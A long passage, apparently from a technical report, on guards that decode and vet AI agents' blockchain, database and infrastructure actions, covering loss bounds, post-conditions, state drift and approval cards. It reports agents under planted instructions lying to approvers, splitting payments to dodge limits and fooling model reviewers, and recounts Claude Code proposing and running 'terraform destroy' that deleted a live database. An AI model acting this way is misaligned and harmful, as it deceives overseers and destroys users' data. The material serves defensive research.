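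Missing entries have been a bigger problem than collisions. *SigRec* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined every contract on Ethereum up to January 2021. The most popular database at the time lacked 75.4 percent of the distinct function signatures, and 40.2 percent of distinct contract programs had at least one function missing from the database. The databases have grown much larger since then, so coverage is probably better today.

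Chen and colleagues' tool, SigRec, infers the types of a contract's arguments from the instructions that unpack them, so it doesn't need a database. For example, code that reads a 32-bit number discards all the other bits. An address looks like a 160-bit number, but contracts don't do arithmetic on addresses, so SigRec classifies a 160-bit value as an address if the code never uses it in a calculation. SigRec finds these instructions by stepping through the code with symbols in place of the argument values. This takes 0.074 seconds per function on average.

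*EVMole* is a newer tool that uses a similar method, and the developer toolkit Foundry includes it. Both sets of results come from the tools' own developers:

| Tool | Test set | Functions with all argument types correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigRec | 211,945 distinct signatures from open-source contracts | 98.7% |
| SigRec | the 1,104 of these with structs or nested arrays | 61.3% |
| EVMole | 223,316 functions from 10,000 Solidity contracts | 93.2% |
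| EVMole | 38,759 functions from 1,000 Vyper contracts | 54.6% |

A struct is a group of fields that a function treats as one argument. Vyper is a less common language for writing contracts. SigRec scored 97.8 percent on Vyper, but its scores aren't directly comparable with EVMole's because the tests used different contracts, and SigRec's test counted each distinct signature once while EVMole's counted every function. The best older tool in SigRec's comparison scored 76.2 percent on the open-source Solidity contracts.

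All these accuracy figures come from contracts with known source code, because the results have to be checked against it. They may overstate accuracy for contracts whose developers deliberately hid the source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer can replace the instructions that SigRec recognises with equivalent ones that it doesn't.

More recent tools, such as Neural-FEBI and DeepInfer, don't rely on hand-written rules, according to *Interaction-Aware Vulnerability Detection in Smart Contract Bytecodes* (2024). *Augmenting Smart Contract Decompiler Output through Fine-grained Dependency Analysis* (2025) reports that SigRec and DeepInfer recover the types of a function's arguments but not those of the contract's stored variables. Knowing the stored variables' types would help show what a call changes.

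### What the recovered types leave unknown

Even a perfect list of types leaves out most of what an approver needs. `transfer(address,uint256)` and `approve(address,uint256)` have the same type list, but the first sends tokens now and the second lets someone else take them later. The types also don't indicate which token a number refers to, how many decimals that token uses, or whether an address receives money or provides it.

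Some type errors matter more than others. SigRec can't distinguish text from raw bytes if the contract never reads an individual byte of the argument. If the guard treats the argument as text, it may miss another call encoded there.

The types are still enough to check that each argument is well formed. Chen and colleagues checked 91 million transactions this way and found invalid arguments in about 1 percent of them. Seventy-three of these transactions were "short address" attacks, in which missing bytes at the end of an address shift the next argument and make the amount much larger. A guard can reject such calls without knowing the function's name.

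To learn what an unknown function does, the guard could have a language model reconstruct the source code. In *SCDBench*, Qin, Song and Gervais (2026) tested this on 600 real contracts. They compiled each reconstruction, replayed the original contract's recorded calls on it, and compared the returned data, errors, logs and stored values. The best model fully reproduced the tested behaviour of only 42 contracts, or 7 percent.

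Qin and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5. Newer models may do better, since stronger models scored higher in the test and a single chance to fix compilation errors also helped. But a higher score wouldn't make a reconstruction safe to rely on, because the replayed calls covered 77.8 percent of the code. A reconstruction could pass every test and still differ from the original contract in the rest. It can help an expert investigate a contract, but the guard shouldn't copy it into the effect descriptor as fact.

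### How many contracts have a usable interface

Qin and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of contracts on Ethereum have no verified source code. That figure overstates the problem, because many contracts are copies or see little use. Chen and colleagues found only 368,679 distinct programs among the 37 million contracts in their data.

*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (2025) examined the 50,000 contracts with the most transactions since 2021 and found that 7,328, or 15 percent, had no public source code. A guard could therefore get an interface for about 85 percent. Developers had apparently obfuscated 4.2 percent of the closed-source contracts, or roughly 300, which together held over $37 million in August 2025. The study counts each contract once, so it doesn't give the share of transactions that a guard could decode, which depends on the contracts the agent uses.

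Coverage is improving. In July 2026, Sourcify (2026) reported 38.5 million verified contracts across all the blockchains it supports, up from 11 million at the end of 2025.

Even a published interface (ABI) may not be enough to decode an action fully. Sourcify gives the example of an ordinary trade on the exchange Uniswap, which calls a function with a string of one-byte commands and a list of encoded inputs. The ABI identifies both arguments, but the guard needs a separate decoder for Uniswap's commands to find out what the trade does.

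### Allow, refuse or unresolved

A guard doesn't always need to know every field. Let K be the facts that the guard has established about an action, and let C(K) be the set of all complete actions consistent with those facts. If P is the policy, the guard can give one of three results:

- **Allow** if P allows every action in C(K).
- **Refuse** if P allows none of them.
- **Unresolved** if P allows some and refuses others.

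Suppose the reference text on the landlord's payment is unreadable, but every other field is known:

| Policy | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at most 200 euros to the landlord | 120 euros | allow |
| at most 200 euros to the landlord | 1,200 euros | refuse |
| no medical information may leave | 120 euros | unresolved |

The unreadable text doesn't affect whether the payment is within the spending limit, so blocking the payment under that policy would be pointless. But the text could determine whether the payment violates a policy on medical information.

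Only facts that the guard has verified may narrow C(K), the set of complete actions that fit the known facts. If the guard excludes every other text because the agent claims that the text says "boiler repair", it is again trusting the agent's summary. If no complete action fits the facts, the guard has made an error or received contradictory data, and it should refuse the action.

For programs, Rice's theorem means that the guard often can't compute C(K) exactly, but it can use a larger set that contains C(K). If the policy allows every action in the larger set, it also allows every action in C(K), and the same holds for refusals. An overestimate can turn a clear answer into "unresolved", but it can't cause the guard to allow a harmful action. For instance, a simple checker might conclude only that the photo script can change files in `photos` and `archive`, which is enough if the policy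 permits any change to those two folders.

Policies usually consist of several rules, and it is easier to check each rule separately. The guard refuses an action if any rule forbids it, allows it if every rule permits it, and otherwise returns "unresolved". This method can return "unresolved" for an action that should be refused under every possible reading of the bytes. For example, the guard may know that a payment repeats either weekly or monthly but not which. If one rule forbids weekly payments and another forbids monthly ones, each check alone is unresolved, even though the payment breaks one of the rules either way. This mistake is safe as long as the guard doesn't let unresolved actions run without limits.

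### Computing the largest possible loss

A policy can also set a limit on how much money an action puts at risk, and the guard can sometimes enforce this limit without decoding the action. Suppose a trading agent submits this call to contract X:

```
target         X, no published interface
value          0.05 ether
gas limit      200,000
maximum fee    20 gwei per unit of gas
calldata       100 bytes, unknown function
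```

The agent's account holds 10 ether and 900 USDC. Its owner has already allowed X to take up to 50 USDC. In this example, one ether is worth 2,500 dollars and one USDC is worth one dollar.

Let v be the value sent, g the gas limit and f the maximum fee per unit of gas. For each token i, let A<sub>i</sub> be X's allowance and B<sub>i</sub> the account's balance, all converted to dollars. Then

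largest loss = v + g × f + Σ min(A<sub>i</sub>, B<sub>i</sub>).

The value is 125 dollars. The fee is at most 200,000 × 20 gwei, which is 0.004 ether or 10 dollars. The allowance adds 50 dollars, so the largest loss is 185 dollars. The guard can get the value and the fee limit from the bytes, but it has to read the allowance and balance from the blockchain through a server that the agent doesn't control.

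This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The account has no code of its own, and the transaction is an ordinary call, so X can't act as the account.
- X isn't a token that the account owns, and it doesn't hold deposits for the account. If X were the USDC contract, an unknown call could send away all 900 USDC.
- Every token contract enforces its allowances.
- No other contract will move the account's money because X asks it to, or because the account started the transaction.

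If X had an unlimited allowance, it could take the whole 900-dollar balance, and the largest loss would rise to 1,035 dollars. Any USDC that arrived later would also be at risk. If the owner set the allowance to zero first, the largest loss would fall to 135 dollars.

The guard can allow this call under a policy that permits at most 200 dollars of risk per call to an unfamiliar contract, but it cannot tell whether the call satisfies a policy that requires the account to receive at least 100 USDC in return. Twenty calls like this one could lose 20 × 135 + 50 = 2,750 dollars, so the guard needs to limit the running total as well as the risk of each call.

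A separate account makes the calculation safer. If the owner puts 0.06 ether (150 dollars) in a new account with no tokens, deposits or permissions, and the agent makes the call from there, the loss can't exceed that amount. The guard no longer has to find every allowance or rely on token contracts to enforce them.

### Responding to an unresolved action

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
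| refuse | the possible harm is large or has no known limit | blocks some legitimate work |
| ask for a decodable form | the agent can express the same action more simply | delay, and sometimes no such form exists |
| run with limits | the guard can confine the harm | accepts a loss up to the limit, and tight limits can break the task |
| escalate | the approver has evidence that the guard lacks | takes the approver's time and can encourage careless approval |

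A guard can refuse any action it cannot fully decode. Sourcify's March 2025 article advises people never to interact with unverified contracts, because there is no way to tell what they really do. Following that advice would rule out about 15 percent of the most-used contracts, and a guard without a decoder for Uniswap's commands would also refuse routine trades. Users may turn off a guard that refuses too often.

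A refusal doesn't have to be permanent. If most of an agent's unresolved actions involve the same few services, an engineer can write a decoder for each service once, and later calls will go through. The guard can also refuse only the actions it can't confine. The objection is therefore a good reason not to refuse every unresolved action, but a weak reason to allow those whose harm the guard can't limit. For example, the guard should refuse an unreadable call from an account that holds a company's reserves, even if that delays a legitimate transfer.

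The guard can ask the agent to resubmit the action in a form it can decode. It can tell the agent which part it couldn't read, as it did with the missing variable in Anna's command. The agent might replace a script with separate file operations or supply the values behind a hash. The guard must check the new version from the beginning, because the new version may be a different action. It should also limit attempts, since an agent under hostile influence could keep trying variations until the guard misread one.

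If a guard can't decode a script that would change a user's photo folder, it can run the script in a sandbox on a copy of the folder, with no network access and with limits on time and memory. It can then list the resulting file changes, which it can decode, and apply them to the real folder only if they are acceptable. This method doesn't suit actions such as sending an email, which can't be undone once the guard has seen the result.

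**Escalating.** An approver who sees only unreadable bytes is signing blind, like the signers at Bybit. Escalation helps only if the approver can find out more, for example by phoning the service's developer or asking an engineer to examine the contract. The guard should show what it knows and mark what it doesn't:

```
Known      send 0.05 ether to X, fee at most 0.004 ether
Unknown    100 bytes of instructions to X
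At risk    up to 185 dollars, under the listed assumptions
```

The guard shouldn't fill the "unknown" line with the agent's explanation. If it displays the explanation at all, it should do so separately and label it as the agent's claim.

The launch of clear signing in May 2026 included a draft standard, ERC-8213, for calls that a wallet can't translate into readable fields. Collins describes it as a "bytes-level fallback". Sourcify has suggested a related check: the computer and the hardware wallet each turn a hash of the transaction into a row of emojis, and the user compares them. A difference would show that the two devices have different transactions. But a compromised computer could display the emojis for the real transaction beside a false description of it, so the user needs to compute the hash of the intended transaction on a separate, trusted machine. Even then, a match confirms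 only that the bytes are the same, and the user still has to find out what they do.

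## Checking effects that depend on the state of the system

A guard may be unable to predict an action's effect even after decoding every byte of it. Suppose an agent manages a company's wallet on Ethereum and proposes to swap 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token worth one ether. The swap goes to a pool, a contract that holds both tokens and trades one for the other. The calldata fixes the pool's address and the amount to sell, but the amount of WETH the wallet receives depends on what the pool holds when the swap runs, and someone else's trade may change that first.

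State drift is a change in the system between the check and the execution that alters what the action does. The approved bytes stay the same, so the digest that ties an approval to an action can't reveal it.

| What the bytes fix | What can change before the action runs |
|---|---|
| a contract's address | the contract's owner replaces its code |
| an amount of a token to send | the token's owner raises the fee on each transfer |
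| an amount to swap | the price moves |
| a name, such as a web address or a link to a folder | the name points somewhere else |

A guard can often look up a name once and put the result in the action, so the executor has nothing left to look up. Code, fees and prices are harder because the guard doesn't control them.

### What a simulation proves

Simulation means running the action on a copy of the system and recording what changes. A wallet can run the swap on a copy of the latest blockchain state and display "−10,000 USDC, +3.96 WETH" without sending the transaction. If the simulator follows Ethereum's rules and its data is genuine, the result proves what the transaction would do from that state. This includes the effects of further calls between contracts, even contracts whose interfaces are unpublished.

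A simulation's result doesn't prove what the transaction will do from a later state. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten browser wallets and security add-ons that offer simulation. In all ten, the preview could be wrong if another transaction ran first in the same block, which the paper calls an inherent limitation of simulators. A simulator must also fill in some values that aren't known until execution, and a malicious developer can write a contract that is harmless only with the filled-in values. The wallets MetaMask and Rabby responded to this finding by hiding previews that depend on such values.

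A preview's accuracy also depends on its data, which wallets usually get from another company's server. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* proposes checking that data with cryptographic proofs and comparing the answers of several servers. These checks can show that the data is genuine, but the data can still go out of date.

Checking again just before sending shortens the gap between the check and execution. *TxT* (2023) describes a tool that runs a transaction on the current state, then checks whether other transactions have since changed the contracts involved. A change can still arrive after the second check. The gap is much longer for organisations whose members vote on blockchain transactions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) simulates their proposals from the block after submission, before anyone has voted, so the contracts that a proposal uses can change at any time during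 the voting period.

### Proof-Gated Signing

A post-condition is a condition on an action's result that the system enforces at execution. If the result doesn't meet it, the system cancels the action. Many exchanges already support one by letting a swap specify the minimum amount to receive. But the agent fills in that minimum, and an agent under hostile influence can set it to zero.

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, has the guard derive the post-conditions from the owner's policy. The guard holds the signing key, and the company's wallet is a contract that can check conditions. For each action that the agent proposes, which may contain several calls, the process is:

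1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the calls on a local copy of the blockchain. It records the changes in the wallet's balances, any allowances that remain, the owners of contracts that belong to the wallet, and the money that reached other accounts.
2. **Apply the fixed rules.** The guard refuses the action if money goes to an ordinary account that isn't on the list of payees, if an untrusted contract keeps an allowance, if one of the wallet's contracts changes owner, or if a token without a known price moves in or out.
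3. **Check the loss.** A solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist, looks for prices at which the simulated result would break the policy. If it finds some, the guard refuses and gives the agent those prices as the reason.
4. **Compile the post-conditions.** The guard turns the simulated result into bounds. The wallet may not send more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99 percent as much. The solver then checks every outcome within these bounds. If one of them would break the policy, the guard removes the 1 percent tolerance and tries again.
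5. **Enforce them.** The guard signs a single transaction that contains the calls and the bounds. The wallet contract records the balances, runs the calls and compares the result with the bounds. If any bound fails, everything the calls did is undone.

The calls and the checks are atomic, so they take effect together or not at all, and no other transaction can run between them.

The policy limits the loss L that the wallet suffers, measured in dollars:

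L = −Σ (Δ<sub>a</sub> + π<sub>a</sub>) p<sub>a</sub>

For each token a, Δ<sub>a</sub> is the change in the wallet's balance, π<sub>a</sub> is the amount that counts as a payment to a listed payee, and p<sub>a</sub> is the price. In Ghosh's experiments, L could be at most $25 plus 3 percent of the value sent, excluding payments, and the total loss in one session could be at most $5,000. Both limits had to hold for every price within 0.5 percent of the stated price.

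### A swap with a minimum

If the stated prices are $1 for USDC and $2,500 for WETH, the worst case for the wallet in the swap of 10,000 USDC is that USDC is really worth $1.005 and WETH $2,487.50. The wallet then gives up $10,050, and the policy allows a loss of 0.03 × $10,050 + $25 = $326.50.

The simulation returns 3.96 WETH, worth 9,850.50 dollars at the worst price, so the loss is 199.50 dollars and the swap passes. With the 1 percent tolerance, the minimum is 3.9204 WETH, at which the loss would be 298 dollars, which the policy also allows. The guard therefore signs the swap on the condition that the wallet's USDC falls by at most 10,000 and its WETH rises by at least 3.9204.

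If another trade reduces the amount to 3.95 WETH, the swap still goes through. If it reduces the amount to 3.80, the wallet contract cancels the swap. The company keeps its USDC and loses only the transaction fee.

A less favourable simulation leads to a stricter bound or a refusal:

| WETH in the simulation | Loss at the worst prices | Loss with 1 percent less WETH | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
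| 3.96 | $199.50 | $298.00 | sign with a minimum of 3.9204 |
| 3.92 | $299.00 | $396.51 | sign with a minimum of 3.92 |
| 3.90 | $348.75 | not computed | refuse |

With a minimum of 3.92 WETH, any worsening of the price will cancel the swap. Refusing the swap at 3.90 WETH is arguably too strict, because the loss at the stated prices is only 250 dollars, or 2.5 percent.

The worst prices here are easy to find by hand, and Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't strictly need a solver. A solver would matter more for policies that link several tokens, such as one that requires a minimum total holding of dollar tokens.

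### What the theorem guarantees

Ghosh's theorem covers any transaction that completes with these checks. If the solver has shown that every outcome within the bounds satisfies the policy at every price in the band, then the actual outcome satisfies it too, no matter how the blockchain changed after the simulation. This is because the wallet contract cancels any transaction whose outcome is outside the bounds, so a transaction that completes must have an outcome that the solver covered.

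The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The agent can't sign transactions without the guard.
- The wallet contract implements the checks correctly.
- The tokens that the guard tracks report balances truthfully.
- The true prices lie within the band.
- The policy expresses what the owner wants.

The assumption about prices matters because the bounds fix the amount of WETH, not its value in dollars. If ether's market price fell by 5 percent before the swap ran, the wallet could receive the guaranteed 3.9204 WETH and still lose about 700 dollars. A short expiry time on the transaction would reduce this risk.

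The guarantee also excludes some effects. The guard doesn't track collectibles, and it never receives permissions that the owner grants by signing a message, such as Permit. Two of the fixed rules apply fully only to the simulation. For instance, a contract that changes after the check could send ether to an unlisted account, although the bound on the wallet's total ether would still hold.

### The amount written and the amount received

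The first draft of Proof-Gated Signing mistakenly treated a decoded field as an effect. Some tokens deduct a fee from every transfer. Suppose the agent pays a supplier 1,000 units of a token whose owner takes 30 percent. The calldata contains the number 1,000 and the wallet's balance falls by 1,000, but the supplier receives 700.

A decoder can correctly read calldata as "transfer 1,000 units to the supplier" even when the supplier receives less. The draft guard counted all 1,000 units as a payment, so it calculated a loss of zero even though 300 units went to the token's owner. An independent audit found the error. The corrected guard counts only the smaller of the calldata amount and the amount the payee received in the simulation, and treats the rest as a loss.

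That correction alone wouldn't help if the fee rose after the simulation, because the wallet's own balance falls by 1,000 either way. The wallet contract therefore also measures the payee's balance and cancels the payment if too little arrives. Ghosh tested ten payments in which the fee was zero during the check and between 30 and 90 percent at execution. The full version cancelled all ten, while a version without the check on the payee's balance let them through.

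### Results on 260 scenarios

The test suite has 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of ordinary activity, with ten variants of each. Ghosh counted a scenario as harmful if, without any defence, more than a dollar reached the attacker or was destroyed, or if the wallet lost ownership of a vault. This definition doesn't depend on the policy.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Benign scenarios passed (of 120) | Total loss to attacks |
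|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| static allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| simulation and policy, no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without receipt checks | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% (131) | 97.5% (117) | $42,000 |

Simulation alone missed all 50 attacks that relied on state drift, although its previews were accurate when the guard made them. With post-conditions, the wallet contract cancelled 40 of these attacks. In the other ten, the attacker could read the bounds in the pending transaction and trade first, as far as the bounds allowed, but no profitable trade existed, so the swaps ran normally. With other pools or larger trades, such an attacker could take up to roughly 1 percent of the incoming tokens. A wider tolerance makes swaps more reliable but raises the possible loss.

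All nine failures were variants of one attack. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps at a dishonest pool that paid slightly less than a fair price. Each swap lost about 1.8 percent, which the policy allows, so no check on a single swap could have blocked it. The $5,000 session budget stopped each series after a loss of $4,530 to $4,760. Without a guard, the losses ranged from $5,700 to $10,800. An attacker could start again in the next session, so an owner would also need a limit that spans sessions.

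The allowlist, which permits only known contracts and recipients, stopped this slow drain because the dishonest pool wasn't on the list. But it missed 40 of the drift attacks, which used permitted contracts, and it blocked 20 benign swaps. Proof-Gated Signing blocked three benign swaps, all for more than $100,000 in a small pool, where a large trade moves the price.

The session budget also blocks some benign transactions, because it counts ordinary trading fees as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random benign transactions each. Of the 200, 183 went through, and the budget refused nine of the other 17. The checks added about 41,000 gas to a typical transaction, or 10 cents at a fee of 1 gwei and an ether price of $2,500, and each decision took about 0.16 seconds.

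Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review half of the scenarios. It prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks, with or without the simulated results. In five cases, the attacker replaced a pool's code after the check. The model approved two of these when it had only the decoded calls, and all five when it also had a simulation that showed no problem. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but a simulation could plausibly mislead an approver who treats its result as guaranteed.

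Ghosh designed both the guard and the suite, so the 93.6 percent figure doesn't estimate how the guard would do against real attacks. The contracts are also simplified. A second run of the same code gave identical results, which shows only that the tests are repeatable. The drift result is the most likely to carry over, because it follows from the theorem wherever the assumptions hold. Ghosh didn't measure how often real transactions drift, so the size of the problem in practice is unclear.

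### Post-conditions in the blockchain itself

Stacks, a blockchain with its own token, STX, enforces post-conditions for any transaction that includes them. In an example from its documentation, a user agrees to donate 5 STX to a contract, but the contract tries to take 100, so the network cancels the transaction. By default, the network also cancels any transaction that moves an asset its post-conditions don't cover.

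The application's developer normally writes these conditions. For an agent's transaction, the guard should write them, or at least check them, for the same reason it shouldn't rely on the agent's minimum for a swap. The conditions track how much each account sends, not who owns the assets at the end. For a swap, a condition can therefore require the pool to send at least 3.92 units, but it can't require those units to reach the user.

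Ethereum has no equivalent yet. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft that depends on another proposal, would let a transaction end with a step that reads every change the transaction made to balances, storage and code. If a check in that step failed, the network would undo the main part of the transaction but keep the fee, because otherwise attackers could make the network do unlimited work for free.

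Forshtat and colleagues list limits that apply to any check of this kind. An allowance granted last month can still be used in someone else's transaction, which doesn't include the check. A deposit that moves money to another blockchain finishes there later, where the check doesn't apply. The check also shouldn't take its thresholds from data that the transaction can alter. For example, if it compares the WETH received with a price from a contract, the transaction may be able to change that price first.

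### Databases

Databases have offered atomic checks for decades. Take the agent that changes the address of customer 318. The guard can run the statement inside a transaction and look at the result before making it permanent:

```
BEGIN
UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Hill Road' WHERE id = 318
    (the guard checks that exactly one row changed
     and that the customer's orders are intact)
COMMIT if the check passes, ROLLBACK if it fails
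```

According to PostgreSQL's *ROLLBACK* documentation, the command discards all the updates the transaction made. The guard can therefore check the result inside the transaction before committing it. Unlike a simulation, this check reads the changes that would become permanent, including those made by triggers. The guard has to control the connection, or the agent could send `COMMIT` itself.

PostgreSQL locks only the rows that the statement changed, so other programs can change other rows while the guard is checking. A check that adds up a whole table therefore needs the strictest isolation level. Some triggers don't run until the commit, so the guard should force them to run before it checks.

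Rolling back a database transaction doesn't undo everything. In *How to don't update sequence on rollback of a transaction*, a thread on PostgreSQL's mailing list, a user found that a counter kept its new value after a rollback. A rollback also can't recall an email that a database function has already sent.

### Dry runs

Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written configuration, has a built-in dry run. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the existing resources and lists the changes Terraform would make. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes made between planning and applying can alter the final effect, so users should check the final plan again before applying it.

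Terraform can partly enforce this. It records its view of the resources in a state file and numbers each version. According to an answer in HashiCorp's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on, and Terraform rejects the plan if the latest version's number differs. This check is a precondition, meaning it applies to the starting state rather than the result. It catches only changes that Terraform has recorded, so it misses a change that a colleague makes to a server through the cloud provider's website, which leaves the number the same.

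Terraform also doesn't apply changes atomically. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* states that Terraform doesn't automatically roll back a run that fails partway. AWS says its CloudFormation service can return a group of resources to its last known stable state, but recreating a deleted database doesn't bring back its data.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database because a Terraform state file had changed. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. He asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. The agent then unpacked an archive from the old laptop, which replaced the state file with one that listed the live system. It proposed `terraform destroy`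 as the "cleaner and simpler" way to finish, and Grigorev let the agent run it.

A decoder could easily have parsed that command, but the command doesn't list what it deletes, because Terraform takes the list from the state file. Terraform deleted a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots. AWS found another copy and restored it 24 hours later. A dry run of the deletion would have listed the live database, but this would have helped only if someone had read the list. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

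### When no atomic check is available

An agent that sends an email, pays through a bank or clicks a button on another company's website usually can't attach a post-condition. Security researchers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this gap with 66 agent tasks in an earlier paper also called *Mind the Gap*. They rewrote prompts, monitored the state for changes and merged checks with the actions that followed them. Together, these measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 percent.

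*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same gap within a single click. The page can change after an agent chooses a button but before it clicks, so the click does something the agent didn't intend. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents.

Some services accept a precondition. The agent's request includes the version number of the record that the guard checked, and the service rejects the request if the record has changed since the check. This catches changes to that record but not to other data that affects the result.

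The guard can also delay an effect that it can't undo. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into one transaction, makes local changes reversibly, and releases external effects, such as emails, only after checking the whole group. This lets the guard cancel an unsent email because of something that happened later in the task.

Once an action has taken effect, it can only be repaired. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into those that a second action can compensate for and those with no practical remedy. A refund can compensate for a payment, but only if the recipient cooperates. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that few agent systems could undo external effects such as payments. *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy of a file or database record before each destructive action, and recommends human approval for external actions that can't be reversed.

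A saved copy isn't always enough either. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools by how reversible their actions are and ran experiments with files, databases and Git. They found that recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. The copy's location matters too. Grigorev had daily snapshots of his database, but the command that deleted the database also deleted the snapshots. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

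## Deciding from the decoded fields

Once the guard has written an effect descriptor, it has to allow the action, refuse it or ask an approver. Fixed rules should come first because they are exact and take almost no time to run. Kodathala and colleagues measured 36 microseconds to check a call against the policy in their gateway, ASU. A person or a language model then has to judge only the actions that the rules do not decide.

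### Rules before judgment

A household's payment rules might give these results:

| Decoded payment | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 euros to the landlord | up to 200 euros to a known payee | allow |
| 1,200 euros to the landlord | more than 200 euros | ask |
| 120 euros to account 4471-0098 | payee isn't in the address book | ask |
| any amount to an account on a fraud list | forbidden payee | refuse |

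The guard should apply the rules that forbid an action before the rules that allow one. No approver should be able to override a refusal, because an approver may be tired or open to persuasion, and neither affects whether an account number is on the fraud list.

ASU's rules also cover running totals. By default, five non-read actions or $200 in spending within ten minutes triggers a new approval request, even if the user has already agreed to allow similar actions. In tests, an agent that split a large payment into small ones always succeeded without this rule and always failed with it. Rules shouldn't rely on an agent's claim that the user requested an action, because in one test that claim alone let an agent write to its memory without approval.

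Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user, follows a similar order. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the software first allows tools that can't change anything and commands that match the user's own allow rules. It then allows file edits inside the project, which the user can review later through version control, and sends everything else to the model. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python script, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the review.

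### Building the approval card

If the rules don't settle an action, the guard has to show it to someone. In the earlier example of a forged email with a new account number for the landlord, the guard could display this card:

```
PAY 120.00 EUR to account "4471-0098"
Warning     first payment to this account

Repeats     never
Arguments named by the agent
  label     "Landlord"

Agent's explanation (not verified)
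  "Paying 120.00 euros to your landlord"
```

The title lists every recipient, so the reader doesn't have to look further down to find a blind copy or a second payee. Values appear in quotation marks with their types, because the text "true" and the logical value true can look the same on screen but have different effects. Argument names that the agent chose appear in their own section. Otherwise, a reader could mistake an argument called "Verified by bank" for one of the guard's findings.

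Some Unicode characters are blank but take up space, and others reverse the order of the text around them. Enough blank characters can push the important part of a value off the screen. The guard should replace these characters with visible codes, reduce a long run of them to a count, and shorten long values with a warning and a button to expand them. ASU's card also flags any command that passes program text directly to an interpreter, and it keeps the agent's explanation collapsed until the user opens it.

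Two different actions should never produce the same card, but existing software doesn't always ensure this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool server ask the user a question through a form. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's Python software passes the server's text to the user's program unchanged. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The standard directs developers to use a different route for sensitive requests.

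### Testing the card on simulated approvers

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published experiments on how much the source of the displayed text matters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with planted instructions. For each of 609 pairs, they replayed the calls for the user's task and inserted the attacker's calls before the last important one. The simulated agent lied by describing the attacker's calls as the call the user was waiting for.

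A simulated approver compared each card with the user's task. The attack succeeded in 54 percent of pairs when the agent wrote the card, and in 3 percent when the gateway built the card from the call. That 3 percent consisted entirely of actions that the rules allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The 609 pairs contain only 26 different attacks, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 42 to 65 percent for the agent's card and from 0 to 11 percent for the gateway's.

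This approver compared every detail, which no person does reliably. The researchers also simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown. For that approver, 54 percent of attacks succeeded with either the gateway's card or the agent's. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5 percent. Labeling the explanation as untrusted therefore protects only approvers who take the label seriously, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out.

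Another simulated approver read only the prominent fields and sometimes missed a difference. For example, it had a 20 percent chance of missing a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign. When the agent described its actions honestly, 20 percent of attacks succeeded if the card showed only payee and amount, compared with 6 percent if it showed everything. The short card left out the subject, body and extra recipients of emails that the attacker had added.

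No human subjects took part, and the researchers chose the rates at which the approvers missed things. The results are useful for comparing displays, but not for estimating how often people would catch an attack.

### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues also gave 23 harmful requests and 11 similar-looking harmless ones to 15 language models from nine vendors, including recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model judged every request from the agent's description alone, from the decoded card, and from the card without the agent's explanation. With repeated samples, the models made 6,120 decisions.

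| | Agent's description | Decoded card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13–52% | 90–100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

One of the requests was the email with the hidden blind copy. Every model approved it when shown the description but refused it when shown the card. One model justified its approval with "The action matches the user's request exactly", a reasonable conclusion from the text it had. Some harmful and harmless requests had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart using the descriptions alone.

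The description did help when it repeated a suspicious value. Models that saw only the description refused 96 percent of requests with look-alike web addresses, because the agent had copied the address into its description. Models given the card did worst when an attacker had replaced a value with another plausible one, refusing 88 percent of those requests.

Most refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders such as `<report placeholder>` instead of real message bodies. The card displayed the placeholder, and many models objected that the agent was sending it instead of the report. Models gave this reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those, they would have refused about 2 percent of harmless requests. Some models also mentioned the placeholder when they refused harmful requests, but even if all those refusals counted as misses, the card's catch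 rate would still be 92 percent. A full card gives an approver more to object to, so a company should test its cards on real messages before relying on them.

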